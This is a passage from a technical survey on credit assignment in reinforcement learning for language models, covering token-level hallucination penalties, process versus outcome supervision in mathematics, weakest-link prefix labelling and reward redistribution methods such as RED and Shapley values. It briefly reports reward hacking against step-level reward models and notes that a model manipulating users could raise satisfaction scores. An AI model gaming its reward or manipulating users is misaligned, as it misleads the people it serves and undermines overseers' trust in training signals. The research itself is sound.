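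Other methods assign the verdicts to tokens. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, train models to answer from supplied documents. An evaluator checks each claim and then looks for the smallest part that makes it false. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", that might be only the figure. If a response has $N^-$ tokens in such errors and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

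$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{for a token in an error} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{for a token in a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{for any other token} \end{cases}$$

If a response has 3 erroneous tokens and 60 supported ones, each erroneous token gets −1 and each supported token gets +0.05, so the total is zero. If the response has no errors, every token gets 0, so the model isn't rewarded for padding its answers with safe facts.

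This precision helps when the errors are stated outright. On financial questions, the model Qwen3-8B originally gave answers free of unsupported claims 35 per cent of the time. Training with one yes-or-no reward per response raised this to 90 per cent, but informativeness, measured against the original model's answers, fell to 39 per cent. The token-level method achieved 93 per cent for answers free of unsupported claims and 58 per cent for informativeness. Penalising the whole of each false claim, including its correct words, reduced these to 82 and 47 per cent. Some of the lost information was presumably false, but judging by these figures, training against false claims can also encourage omissions.

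Li and colleagues also corrupted the labels on purpose. Their combined score, the proportion of error-free answers multiplied by informativeness, was 53.6 per cent with the original labels. It fell to 48.7 when they left 20 per cent of the erroneous tokens unpenalised, and to 33.2 when they wrongly penalised 20 per cent of the supported tokens. The comparison is a little unfair, because erroneous tokens made up less than 3 per cent of a typical response, so the second change affected many more tokens. It is still direct evidence that penalising harmless text can do serious damage.

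Two further methods combine a score for the whole response with checks on its parts, for models that reason before answering. The method in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reverses the sign of the response's advantage for any sentence whose factual verdict disagrees with it. A true sentence in a bad response therefore gets a positive advantage. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, do this more gradually. If $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $r$ runs from −1 for a contradicted fact to +1 for a supported one, and $w$ is the estimated reliability of that verdict, the tokens that express the fact receive

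$$(1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

The program estimates $w$ by removing the most relevant evidence and measuring how much the verdict changes. Tokens that aren't part of any fact keep the original $A$.

None of these token-level rules can score an implied claim. They start from statements in the text, and Xie and colleagues discard any fact that they can't trace to particular words. Li and colleagues list implicit claims among the cases where their evaluator may assign credit wrongly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to handling omissions because it also rewards recall, the fraction of the facts needed for a good answer that the response includes. If a checklist for Tarn contained the four stated facts and the fact that the share sale came before the discovery, recall would be 4/5. That score applies to the whole response because the missing fact has no position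 in it.

### Penalties and repairs for the Tarn response

Suppose that a judge recognises the false implication and gives the Tarn response an advantage of −1. Suppose also that each of the four facts has $r = 0.9$ and $w = 0.7$. The rules then treat the same true sentences very differently:

| Rule | Number applied to the words of the four facts |
|---|---|
| Whole-response penalty | −1 |
| Claim-level rule of Li and colleagues | 0 |
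| Sign reversal in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* | +1 |
| Weighted rule of Xie and colleagues | +0.33 |

The claim-level rule does nothing because it finds no error. The last two rules make the sentences more likely, even though the judge rejected the response. That is reasonable when a model states a correct fact before reaching a wrong answer, the case these methods address. But when a response uses true facts to mislead, the same correction rewards the model for writing them.

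The whole-response penalty at least discourages the misleading response, but a corrected response could keep every word it penalises. Putting the fundraising and the share sale first removes the suggestion that Tarn hid a known fault. So does keeping the original order and adding a fifth sentence: "The fundraising and the share sale both took place five months before the engineers found the fault."

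The second repair begins with the same four sentences as the misleading response, so penalizing the misleading response also makes those sentences less likely in the repaired one. Comparing the two responses solves part of this problem. If the model writes both versions and they score −1 and 0, subtracting the average gives −0.5 to the first and +0.5 to the second. Provided that training weights every token equally, the updates to the four shared sentences cancel, and the model becomes less likely to stop after the fourth sentence and more likely to write the fifth. But this works only if the model sometimes writes the fifth sentence. If every attempt leaves it out and scores −1, subtracting the average gives every attempt a score of 0, and the model learns nothing from them.

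The marker that ends the response is therefore the token closest to being at fault. But the model could also have given the date at the very beginning or after the second sentence, and it wrote nothing false at any of these places. No token is to blame for an omission, because the fault is that a sentence is missing. Penalising the end marker would encourage longer responses without indicating what they should add.

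## Process and outcome supervision in mathematics: finding the faulty step

A bad result is easier to trace to its source in mathematics than in the cases of harm described so far. A program can check the final answer, a person can check each line of working, and a solution with a wrong answer nearly always contains a wrong step. This has let researchers directly compare training data that has one verdict per finished solution (outcome supervision) with training data that has a verdict on each step (process supervision).

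### Right answers from wrong steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems answered wrongly, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains a wrong step. In one of their examples, the model correctly calculates that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its working includes the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

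"Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" compares a model rewarded only for correct final answers with one trained to imitate worked solutions written by people. The two models gave wrong final answers at similar rates (23.5 and 22.3 per cent). Among solutions with correct final answers, however, 19.8 per cent of the first model's contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4 per cent of the second's. These faulty-step rates are rough because the raters often disagreed. The first model's rate was 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

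Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to judge solutions, one on step labels and another only on final-answer labels. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, which could be a false statement or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. All the steps before it counted as correct, and that step and everything after it as incorrect. The model trained on final-answer labels matched those labels only 77 per cent of the time, but matched the step labels 85 per cent of the time. This may be because recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer independently.

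The model rewarded directly for correct answers had a trace error of 12.4 per cent when a reward model chose among its solutions. Training it on the outcome-based reward model's scores instead reduced this to 5.5 per cent. A reward model trained only on outcomes can therefore learn a lot about steps. But Uesato and colleagues warned that this may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Elsewhere, bad behaviour can improve the outcome score, as when manipulating users makes them report more satisfaction.

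### Labelling up to the first error

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, using GPT-4, harder problems and far more step labels. Their labellers knew the correct final answer and marked steps as positive, negative or neutral. In nearly all of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers chose most of these solutions because they were convincing but wrong.

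One of their examples shows why it makes sense for labellers to stop at the first mistake. The model has to find the average score in a class of 30, where 20 students scored 80, 8 scored 90 and 2 scored 100. It correctly writes the total as 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2, but in the seventh line it wrongly rewrites this as 80 × 21 + 90 × 8 + 100. It then adds up the new expression correctly, divides by 30 and answers 83.33 instead of 84. If labellers stop at the seventh line, they don't have to decide whether correct arithmetic based on a wrong total counts as a mistake, which they could reasonably disagree about.

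Stopping at the first mistake also kept the comparison with outcome supervision fair, because the step labels then added only the position of that mistake, if there was one, to the overall verdict on the solution.

The outcome-supervised reward model was trained to predict, at every token, whether the whole solution was correct, so every token in a solution had the same target. The basic policy-gradient update also treats all tokens alike, but it trains the model that writes the response, not a reward model. The process-supervised reward model was trained to predict, at the end of each step, whether that step was correct. A solution's score was the product of the predicted probabilities that its steps were correct. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write many solutions to each test problem and let each reward model choose one. With 1,860 solutions per problem, the process-supervised model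 chose a correct one for 78.2 per cent of 500 problems, more than the outcome-supervised model or a majority vote. On 234 recent examination questions, with 100 solutions each, the process-supervised model scored 72.9 per cent, the outcome-supervised model 63.8 and majority voting 61.3.

Those two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the data could explain part of the gap. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, controlled experiment in which the large process-supervised model took the place of the human labellers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

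| Label | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Steps | The large model's verdict on each step, up to the first error |
| Whole solution | "Correct" only if the large model accepted every step |
| Final answer | Whether the answer matched the known one |

Step labels worked best at every amount of data, and whole-solution labels worked better than final-answer labels. Final-answer labels did worse than whole-solution labels because the final-answer check accepts solutions that reach the right answer by wrong steps. The comparison between step labels and whole-solution labels matters more for credit assignment. The same judge produced both by the same standard, so the difference in results comes from knowing where the first error is. Lightman and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, where most solutions contain an error, learning that one more solution is wrong provides little information. Similarly,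 if a model nearly always responds harmfully to a prompt, learning that one more response is harmful would provide little information.

The neutral label is also relevant to harm because labellers could use it for a step that was technically valid but subtly misleading, which fairly describes every sentence in the Tarn response. Whether neutral counts as correct or incorrect would therefore decide the verdict on the whole response. The choice made little difference in mathematics, where the process-supervised model scored 78.2 per cent when the researchers counted neutral steps as correct and 77.4 per cent when they counted them as incorrect.

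Lightman and colleagues tested only how well the reward models chose between finished solutions, and did not use the scores to train GPT-4. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training with a step model's scores in GRPO, instead of a final-answer check, makes reward hacking much more likely, where the model being trained learns to exploit errors in the scoring.

### What total scores can teach about steps

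Step labels might have won because outcome labels contain too little information, or because existing methods use outcome labels badly. A theorem by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie supports the second explanation, under certain conditions. They start with $n$ solutions of $H$ steps each, written by an old model, and assume that each solution's total score $R$ is the sum of its step scores. An algorithm then looks for the scoring function whose sums best fit the known totals:

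$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h^i, a_h^i) - R^i\Big)^2$$

Here $s_h$ is the situation before step $h$ and $a_h$ is the step. Any training method that needs step scores can then use $\hat r$. If $\hat r$ is used to predict the average score of a new model, the theorem limits the error, with probability at least $1-\delta$, to a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

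where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate scoring functions, one of which has to be correct. $C$ measures how well the old data cover the new model's behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often the new model takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the old model did. If the new model does something ten times as often, $C$ is at least 10.

The result is surprising because errors in the step scores can cancel. A solution's total may be right even though one step scores too high and another too low by the same amount. The damage is limited because different solutions pass through the same situations. Suppose that two routes lead into a situation and two lead out, and that the fitted totals are right for all four combinations. Both routes in must then have the same error, and both routes out must have the opposite error. The fitted scores may be too high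 for one half and too low for the other, but the total is right whichever routes a new model takes.

But when a model writes text token by token, the situation before each token is the whole prefix, and two different prefixes never lead to the same situation. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie acknowledge, in their discussion of DPO, that $C$ then becomes a ratio between the probabilities of complete responses. If a new model makes each of 20 choices twice as likely as the old one did, that ratio is $2^{20}$, or about a million. The theorem still holds, but it no longer improves on the older results, which required impractical amounts of data.

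The theorem also applies only to a fixed collection of old solutions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that choose what to try next, and identifies problems that are easy with a score for each step but fundamentally harder with one score at the end. For models that check solutions, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives that outcome supervision needs about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as process supervision, where $n$ is now the number of steps, provided that no step is redundant. That would be about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. This doesn't contradict Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, whose claim of equivalence ignores factors of this size, but the difference matters to anyone paying for labels.

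### Why advantages can serve as step rewards

Many methods estimate the value of each prefix by sampling continuations from it, then use that value as the reward for the step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie show that this can train the wrong behaviour, but that rewarding the change in prefix value, called the advantage, cannot if the estimates are exact.

Their counterexample has two choices. In concrete terms, a model first picks an ambitious or a safe method, then finishes carefully or carelessly. The second column below shows the final scores. The prefix values come from a reference model that always picks the ambitious method and finishes carelessly.

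| Solution | Final score | Sum of prefix values after each step | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious, careful | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Ambitious, careless | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Safe, careful | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |
| Safe, careless | 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 |

A model that maximises the sum of prefix values learns to choose the safe method and gets 2/3 when it could have had 1. The safe method's prospect of at least 1/2 counts once after the first step and again as part of the final score. Advantages count each change only once, so the intermediate values cancel. For a response $y$ to prompt $x$, scored at the end,

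$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(s_t, y_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = R - V(x)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$, and $V(s_{T+1})$ is the actual score $R$. Since $V(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, the advantages rank responses as the original score does. Changing the reference model that supplies the values changes how the credit is distributed, but not the ranking.

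This freedom becomes important when harm appears only at the end. At first it may seem that a sum of step scores can't represent the A-B-C response at all, since no fixed penalties for A, B and C fit its scores. But a step's score in this theory may depend on what came before, so A can score 0, B after A can score 0, and C after both can score −1. The trouble is that the totals don't single out this division. Another is to give each of the three segments −1/3 and let the end marker, which is also a token, make up the difference:

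| Response | Blame on C alone | Blame shared equally | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, end | 0 + 0 | −1/3 + 1/3 | 0 |
| A, B, end | 0 + 0 + 0 | −1/3 − 1/3 + 2/3 | 0 |
| A, B, C, end | 0 + 0 − 1 + 0 | −1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 + 0 | −1 |

Both divisions fit the data perfectly and favour the same responses, so a model trained to maximise either would learn to avoid the combination. However, the two divisions identify different sentences as harmful. The theorem guarantees accurate predictions of total scores, but not correct blame. To locate a fault from total scores alone, we need another assumption about how faults in the parts relate to the verdict on the whole.

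### The weakest-link assumption

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) propose assuming that a mathematical solution is wrong if and only if at least one step is wrong. They aim to use only final answers to train a process reward model, which judges each step. They compare this assumption with two established ways of assigning credit.

Uniform assignment adds up or averages the step scores and trains the result to match the verdict. Every step of a wrong solution, including the correct ones, then gets the same push. Causal assignment samples continuations from each step and labels the step by how often they reach the right answer. This measures the chance of success from that step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. A correct first step in a very hard problem may get a bad label because the model usually makes a mistake later, while a wrong step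 may get a good label because the model usually corrects the error.

Weakest-link assignment looks for the wrong step. It belongs to multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning for data with labels only on groups. A typical example is a large tissue image that a doctor has marked as diseased without indicating where. Each group is called a bag, and its members are called instances. The multiple-instance assumption is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive.

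Jia, Fang and colleagues do not use single steps as the instances, because after an error it is unclear what it would mean for a later step to be correct, as in the class-average example. They use prefixes. If $\tau_{:t}$ is the problem and the first $t$ steps, its label $y(\tau_{:t})$ is 1 if there is an error anywhere in it and 0 otherwise. Adding more steps can't remove the error, so the labels can only stay the same or rise:

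$$y(\tau_{:t+1}) \ge y(\tau_{:t})$$

Under the monotonicity condition, prefix labels never change from 1 back to 0. The label of the whole solution is therefore the largest of its prefix labels, which is the multiple-instance assumption. If a ten-step solution first goes wrong at step 7, its first six prefixes have label 0 and the last four have label 1, so the faulty step is where the label changes.

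### Why taking the maximum failed

Max pooling is the obvious way to train on this assumption. A model predicts the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error, and training compares the largest $p_t$, taken as the prediction for the whole solution, with the verdict. Jia, Fang and colleagues tried this first. The model's ability to find errors improved briefly and then collapsed. It had become an outcome reward model, and its average predictions across 1,024 wrong solutions stayed near zero for all the early steps and rose sharply at the last one.

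The cause is that the prefixes overlap. In a tissue image, a healthy patch contains little information about a diseased patch elsewhere, but the last prefix of a solution contains all the others. A model can therefore predict the verdict from the last prefix alone, and max pooling never penalises this. If its predictions for a wrong four-step solution are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the maximum is 1 and the loss is zero, even if the error was in step 2.

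Their replacement, softmax-weighted-sum pooling, uses a weighted average in which larger predictions have larger weights:

$$\hat p = w_1 p_1 + \dots + w_T p_T, \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(p_t/\alpha)}{\exp(p_1/\alpha) + \dots + \exp(p_T/\alpha)}$$

The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the largest predictions dominate. For predictions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9. The pooled value is 0.62 with $\alpha = 1$ and 0.84 with $\alpha = 0.2$. Every prefix keeps some weight, so the collapsed predictions no longer match the label. With $\alpha = 1$, predictions of 0, 0, 0 and 1 pool to only 0.48 for a solution whose label is 1. Raising the third prediction to 1 increases this to 0.73, so training pushes the model to recognise errors earlier. Anthropic applies a related softmax weighting to losses in Constitutional Classifiers++, a deployed safety classifier.

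But predicting 1 for every prefix would fit a wrong solution best. Only the correct solutions prevent this, because they contain similar opening steps and have the label 0. The proof by Jia, Fang and colleagues therefore requires that, for some fixed $M$, no group of correct prefixes occurs in wrong solutions more than $M$ times as often as in correct ones. If this holds and $\alpha$ is small enough, the true prefix labels are the only predictions that minimise the expected loss. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach that minimum.

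The A-B-C response shows what happens when $\alpha$ is too large. Suppose that some responses stop harmlessly after A and B while others go on to C, and that a classifier's scores are already correct: 0 for A, 0 for A-B and 1 for A-B-C. Jia, Fang and colleagues hold the weights fixed while calculating each update, because otherwise an early misjudgement can reinforce itself. Each harmful response then pushes each of the scores for A and A-B up with a strength of $e^{-1/\alpha}$, and each harmless one pushes them down with a strength of 1/2.

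With $\alpha = 1$, the upward push is 0.37. If three quarters of the responses continue to C, there are three upward pushes for each downward one, totaling 1.10 against 0.50, and training begins to mark the harmless openings as harmful. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the upward push is only 0.0067, so the scores stay at 0 unless there are more than 74 harmful responses for every harmless one. A small $\alpha$ therefore helps keep harmless openings from being marked as harmful, but it also concentrates training on one prefix, much as max pooling does.

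### How well the method finds the first error

The main test was ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first error, if any. A reward model must either identify that step or classify the solution as correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on wrong and correct solutions. Jia, Fang and colleagues trained their method and several others on final answers, starting from two language models. The others included ImplicitPRM, which uses uniform assignment; MathShepherd, which uses causal assignment; and PQM, which estimates where the first error is and learns to rank the steps.

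| Method | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MathShepherd | 21.8 | 27.8 |
| ImplicitPRM | 30.9 | 32.5 |
| PQM | 30.2 | 38.1 |
| Weakest link | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The new method has the best averages, but on the larger model its advantage comes from the easier problems. On the school problems it found the first error in 51 per cent of wrong solutions and accepted 92 per cent of correct ones. On the hardest set it accepted 85 per cent of correct solutions but found the first error in only 11 per cent of wrong ones. ImplicitPRM and PQM had higher F1 scores on that set. When the reward models chose the best of several solutions, the new method averaged 55.2 per cent, compared with 54.2 for the next best. The method also needed some step labels, because Jia, Fang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using one of the four ProcessBench sets.

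Another experiment judged each solution on its working as well as its final answer. The researchers took 30,000 solutions from PRM800K, labelled each as wrong if the human labellers had found any error in it, and discarded the step labels. With a different language model and $\alpha = 0.2$, the method scored 64.3, close to a reward model trained on the step labels. On a collection covering 14 subjects, including law and health, it scored 46.0 and the step-trained model 49.5. These results are encouraging for locating harm, because someone who judges a response for safety also normally reads all of it.

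Jia, Fang and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that their method does worse than reward models trained on human step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a similar result on ProcessBench, where a model with additional large-scale step supervision had the best overall result and a model trained on automatically estimated step labels did very badly. Another way to get exact labels is to create the errors deliberately. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a symbolic checker to build chains of reasoning with a controlled first error, so the error's position is known from the start.

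### From wrong steps to harmful prefixes

The multiple-instance assumption is that a response's label equals the largest label among its instances. This fails when the instances are isolated steps and the harm comes from their combination. If steps A, B and C are each harmless alone, they all have the label 0, so the maximum is 0 even though the response is harmful. Using prefixes as the instances fixes this, because A and A-B have the label 0 but A-B-C has the label 1, so the maximum is 1.

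The repair works for any harmful response. The last prefix is the response itself, so at least one prefix is harmful, and there must be a first harmful prefix. The assumption can fail only when a harmless response has a harmful prefix.

The first harmful prefix doesn't have the same meaning as the first error in a solution, however:

| Text | Labels of isolated steps | Labels of prefixes | Step where the prefix label changes |
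|---|---|---|---|
| Solution with a wrong second step | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | The wrong step |
| A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | C |
| C, A, B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | B |

In the solution, the label changes at a step that is wrong in itself, whereas in the harmful responses it changes at whichever harmless segment comes last. Reordering the cold remedies could move the change from the night-time remedy to the headache tablets, although the advice would be the same. First-error labelling therefore identifies where the harm becomes complete, which is useful for stopping a response in time, but it doesn't establish that the last segment deserves more blame than the others.

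Labelling prefixes may take less work for harm than for mathematics. A partial solution has no final answer to check, whereas a safety judge can assess a response cut off after any sentence. If the labels are monotonic, the judge doesn't have to read every prefix. For a harmful response of 32 sentences, it can judge the first 16, then 8 or 24 depending on the result, and find the first harmful prefix in five judgements. Alternatively, labelling only every $k$-th step, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls partial supervision, would narrow the change from harmless to harmful down to a stretch of $k$ sentences.

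Omissions are harder to locate than wrong steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that became better at naming the first wrong step in a solution through training that rewarded only their final verdict on it. On multi-step agent tasks, the average improvement was 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, less than in mathematics. The suggested explanation is that agents often fail because of a missing action or insufficient evidence, with no clearly invalid step. The Tarn response has the same kind of fault, a missing date.

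### When later text repairs an earlier sentence

Monotonicity fails if a response becomes harmful and then harmless again. For example, a reply about a kitchen burn might say, "Rub butter on it. That is what many old household books recommend, and it is wrong. Cool the burn under running water." The first sentence alone is bad advice, but the whole reply is good, so the prefix labels go from 1 to 0. Because the largest label is 1, the reply would count as harmful under the multiple-instance rule.

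In training, the error goes the other way. Because the whole reply is labelled 0, training pushes the scores of all its prefixes towards 0, and the classifier learns to accept the advice about butter. Jia, Fang and colleagues studied the equivalent problem in mathematics by replacing up to 20 per cent of their correct solutions with solutions that contained errors, while keeping the label "correct". The F1 score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. A safety classifier might suffer more, because its mislabelled prefixes would mostly be well-known falsehoods that models often quote in order to refute, rather than a broad mixture of errors, and the classifier could fail to detect those falsehoods.

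The same difficulty arises when a model notices and corrects its own mistake in a solution. Jia, Fang and colleagues outline a remedy but do not test it. They would represent the reasoning as a graph linking each conclusion to what it depends on, delete any conclusion that the model has withdrawn, and score only what remains. The error score could then fall when the model corrects itself. For the reply about burns, only the claims that the response does not withdraw would be scored. The Tarn response's safety score would also recover once the fifth sentence was added. Safety scores that recover late in a response also matter for STAR and DeRTa, two methods of training on responses that turn harmful partway.

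Deleting withdrawn claims would be a mistake for some other harms. If a response reveals someone's private address and then tells the reader to ignore it, the reader still has the address. Labels for such harms should stay at 1 whatever follows, so a classifier that covers both kinds of harm would have to treat a retraction as a repair for one kind and disregard it for the other.

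## Splitting one score among tokens: prefix differences, Shapley values and advantages

The weakest-link method trains a new model to find the first error. Reward redistribution avoids this training by taking a reward model that already scores complete responses and dividing each score among the response's tokens or segments. The result is a token-level reward model, which gives every token its own score and requires no further labels. Different rules for dividing the score give very different results for the A-B-C response, which scores −1 because it contains all three segments.

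### Scoring every prefix

The simplest rule scores the response again each time it grows and credits the new piece with the change. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this for toxic language, one sentence at a time. Their judge was Perspective, a widely used classifier that scores text from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (toxic). If $P(y_{\le j})$ is its score for the first $j$ sentences, sentence $j$ receives

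$$r_j = P(y_{\le j-1}) - P(y_{\le j})$$

Suppose the score is 0 before the response begins, then 0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 after its three sentences. The second sentence receives −0.6 and the third +0.1. A single reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for the whole response would not show that the second sentence was the problem.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on openings from the web that tend to provoke toxic continuations. They sampled four continuations of each test opening and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. These scores averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with one reward per response and 0.081 with a reward for each sentence. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent. But Perspective supplied both the rewards and the test scores, and the continuations were at most 48 tokens long, which leaves little room for harm that builds up over several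 steps.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, applied the same idea to single tokens. A typical reward model reads the response from left to right, computes a list of numbers at every token, and converts only the last list into a score. RED converts all of them. If $R(x, y_{\le t})$ is the resulting score for the prompt and the first $t$ tokens, token $t$ receives

$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1})$$

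As with sums of advantages, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving a total of $R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing)$, the score of the complete response minus the score of the prompt alone. RED needs no further training of the reward model and little extra computation. In an example from the paper, a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the model answers yes in a full sentence that scores 0.8. The usual method assigns the entire 0.8 to the end-of-response token, while RED gives the largest share to "Yes".

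For the A-B-C response, a reward model that scored every prefix correctly would output 0, 0 and −1. The differences between successive scores are also 0, 0 and −1, so prefix differencing assigns all the blame to C.

### RED on helpfulness and safety data

Li and colleagues combined RED with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method that trains a second model to predict prefix values while it trains the writer. On general questions, with LLaMA-7B as the writer, the average reward was 1.455 with ordinary PPO and 3.475 with RED. GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original model's 33.5 per cent of the time with ordinary PPO and 59.5 per cent with RED. The gain was smaller for newer models. On summaries of Reddit posts, LLaMA-7B's reward was only slightly higher with RED, at 0.222 compared with 0.218.

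They also tested RED on SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harm. One model scored helpfulness, a separate cost model scored harm, and RED divided both scores among the tokens. The weight on harm was either fixed or adjusted during training. The table shows the percentage of responses that counted as safe in the cost evaluation. RLOO is a simpler alternative to PPO that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses sampled for the same prompt.

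| Training method | Writer | Whole-response scores | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed weight | LLaMA | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| PPO, adjusted weight | LLaMA | 67.2 | 67.3 |
| RLOO, fixed weight | LLaMA | 44.2 | 37.0 |
| PPO, fixed weight | LLaMA3 | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| PPO, adjusted weight | LLaMA3 | 51.6 | 57.3 |

RED helped in three of the five cases, made no real difference in one and made the results worse in the other, which used RLOO. There, RED raised the helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27 but also raised the harm score from 0.85 to 2.05, and Li and colleagues concluded that RLOO failed to keep the two goals apart. GPT-4, instructed to put harmlessness first, did not confirm the decline and judged the RLOO model slightly better with RED than without. The result is also odd because RED could not affect RLOO if RLOO used only each response's total reward. The prompt's score is the same for every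 response in the comparison, so subtracting the average removes it. Either the update also depended on where the rewards were placed within the response, or the difference is partly chance.

Li and colleagues also tested RED with random noise added to the token rewards, adjusting the last reward so that the total stayed the same. Even when the noise was as large as the normal variation among the rewards, training still beat ordinary PPO. This robustness is useful for training, but it means that a better model is weak evidence that RED blamed the right tokens.

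### Shapley values

Prefix differences blame whichever segment comes last. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, removes the effect of order by averaging over all of them. In SCAR, Cao and colleagues treat the $N$ segments of a response as players. If $v(S)$ is again the score with only the segments in $S$, segment $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

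where $\mathcal P$ is the set of all segments. The fraction is the probability that exactly the segments in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. For C, the bracket is zero unless $S$ is {A, B}, when it is −1. The fraction is then 2!·0!/3! = 1/3, so C receives −1/3. A and B receive the same by symmetry.

The exact calculation needs a score for every subset of segments, which means 8 scores for three segments and about a million for 20. SCAR therefore uses an approximation, the Owen value, which groups segments and considers only orders that keep each group together. A text parser supplies the groups, and its choice can change the answer. If it groups A with B, the permitted orders are A-B-C, B-A-C, C-A-B and C-B-A. C comes last in two of the four, so it receives −1/2, while A and B receive −1/4 each, a difference due entirely to the grouping.

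Cao and colleagues tested SCAR on positive film reviews, summaries and helpful answers, but not on safety data. The figures are average rewards on test prompts:

| Task | Score at the end | Score spread evenly | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Helpful answers | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the score evenly helped on two tasks, even though it doesn't identify the important words. SCAR did even better. A language model acting as judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2 per cent of the time, and SCAR's helpful answers 56.3 per cent of the time.

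SCAR can also give some segments of a response positive scores and others negative ones. In a favourable film review, the phrase "disturbing to sit through" received negative scores. An earlier method, attention-based credit, cannot do this because it divides the score according to the reward model's attention weights, which are never negative. In the RED experiments on general questions, attention-based credit did worse than leaving the whole score on the final token. This fits the finding that attention weights are poor at locating toxic words.

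### Sentences first, then tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that dividing a noisy score very finely mostly spreads the noise. People judge whether a claim is right or a refusal is appropriate, so the method divides the score among sentences first and allows only limited differences between the tokens in each sentence.

To find out how much a sentence matters, their program makes up to three copies of the response, each with one word of that sentence deleted. It records how the reward changes and how the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, changes. A regression then fits an influence vector $v_i$ to these pairs of changes. The vectors determine the sentences' shares through a rule borrowed from bargaining theory:

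$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R, \qquad u_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\,\beta_j, \qquad u_i \beta_i = 1$$

The program adjusts the positive numbers $\beta_i$ until the last condition holds, and replaces any $u_i that is not positive with a tiny positive number. If the influence vectors point in unrelated directions, each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector. In the A-B-C response, deleting a product's name from any one segment removes the harm. If the three vectors have equal lengths and unrelated directions, each segment receives −1/3.

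This does not mean that each token's penalty shrinks to a third. A small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens, which gives token $t$ a weight $w_t$. Training then multiplies the advantage $A$ of the whole response by a number based on that weight:

$$A_t = A\,\Big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{w_t}{\bar w}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight, $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, and "clip" restricts the ratio to a fixed range. If A, B and C are equally long and have equal shares, every ratio is 1 and every token receives −1, the same as without splitting the score. With shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, $\lambda = 0.5$ and no clipping, the three segments receive −0.65, −0.80 and −1.55. Because all the weights are positive, a harmless sentence in a bad response never gets a reward, and it gets part of the penalty unless $\lambda$ is 1.

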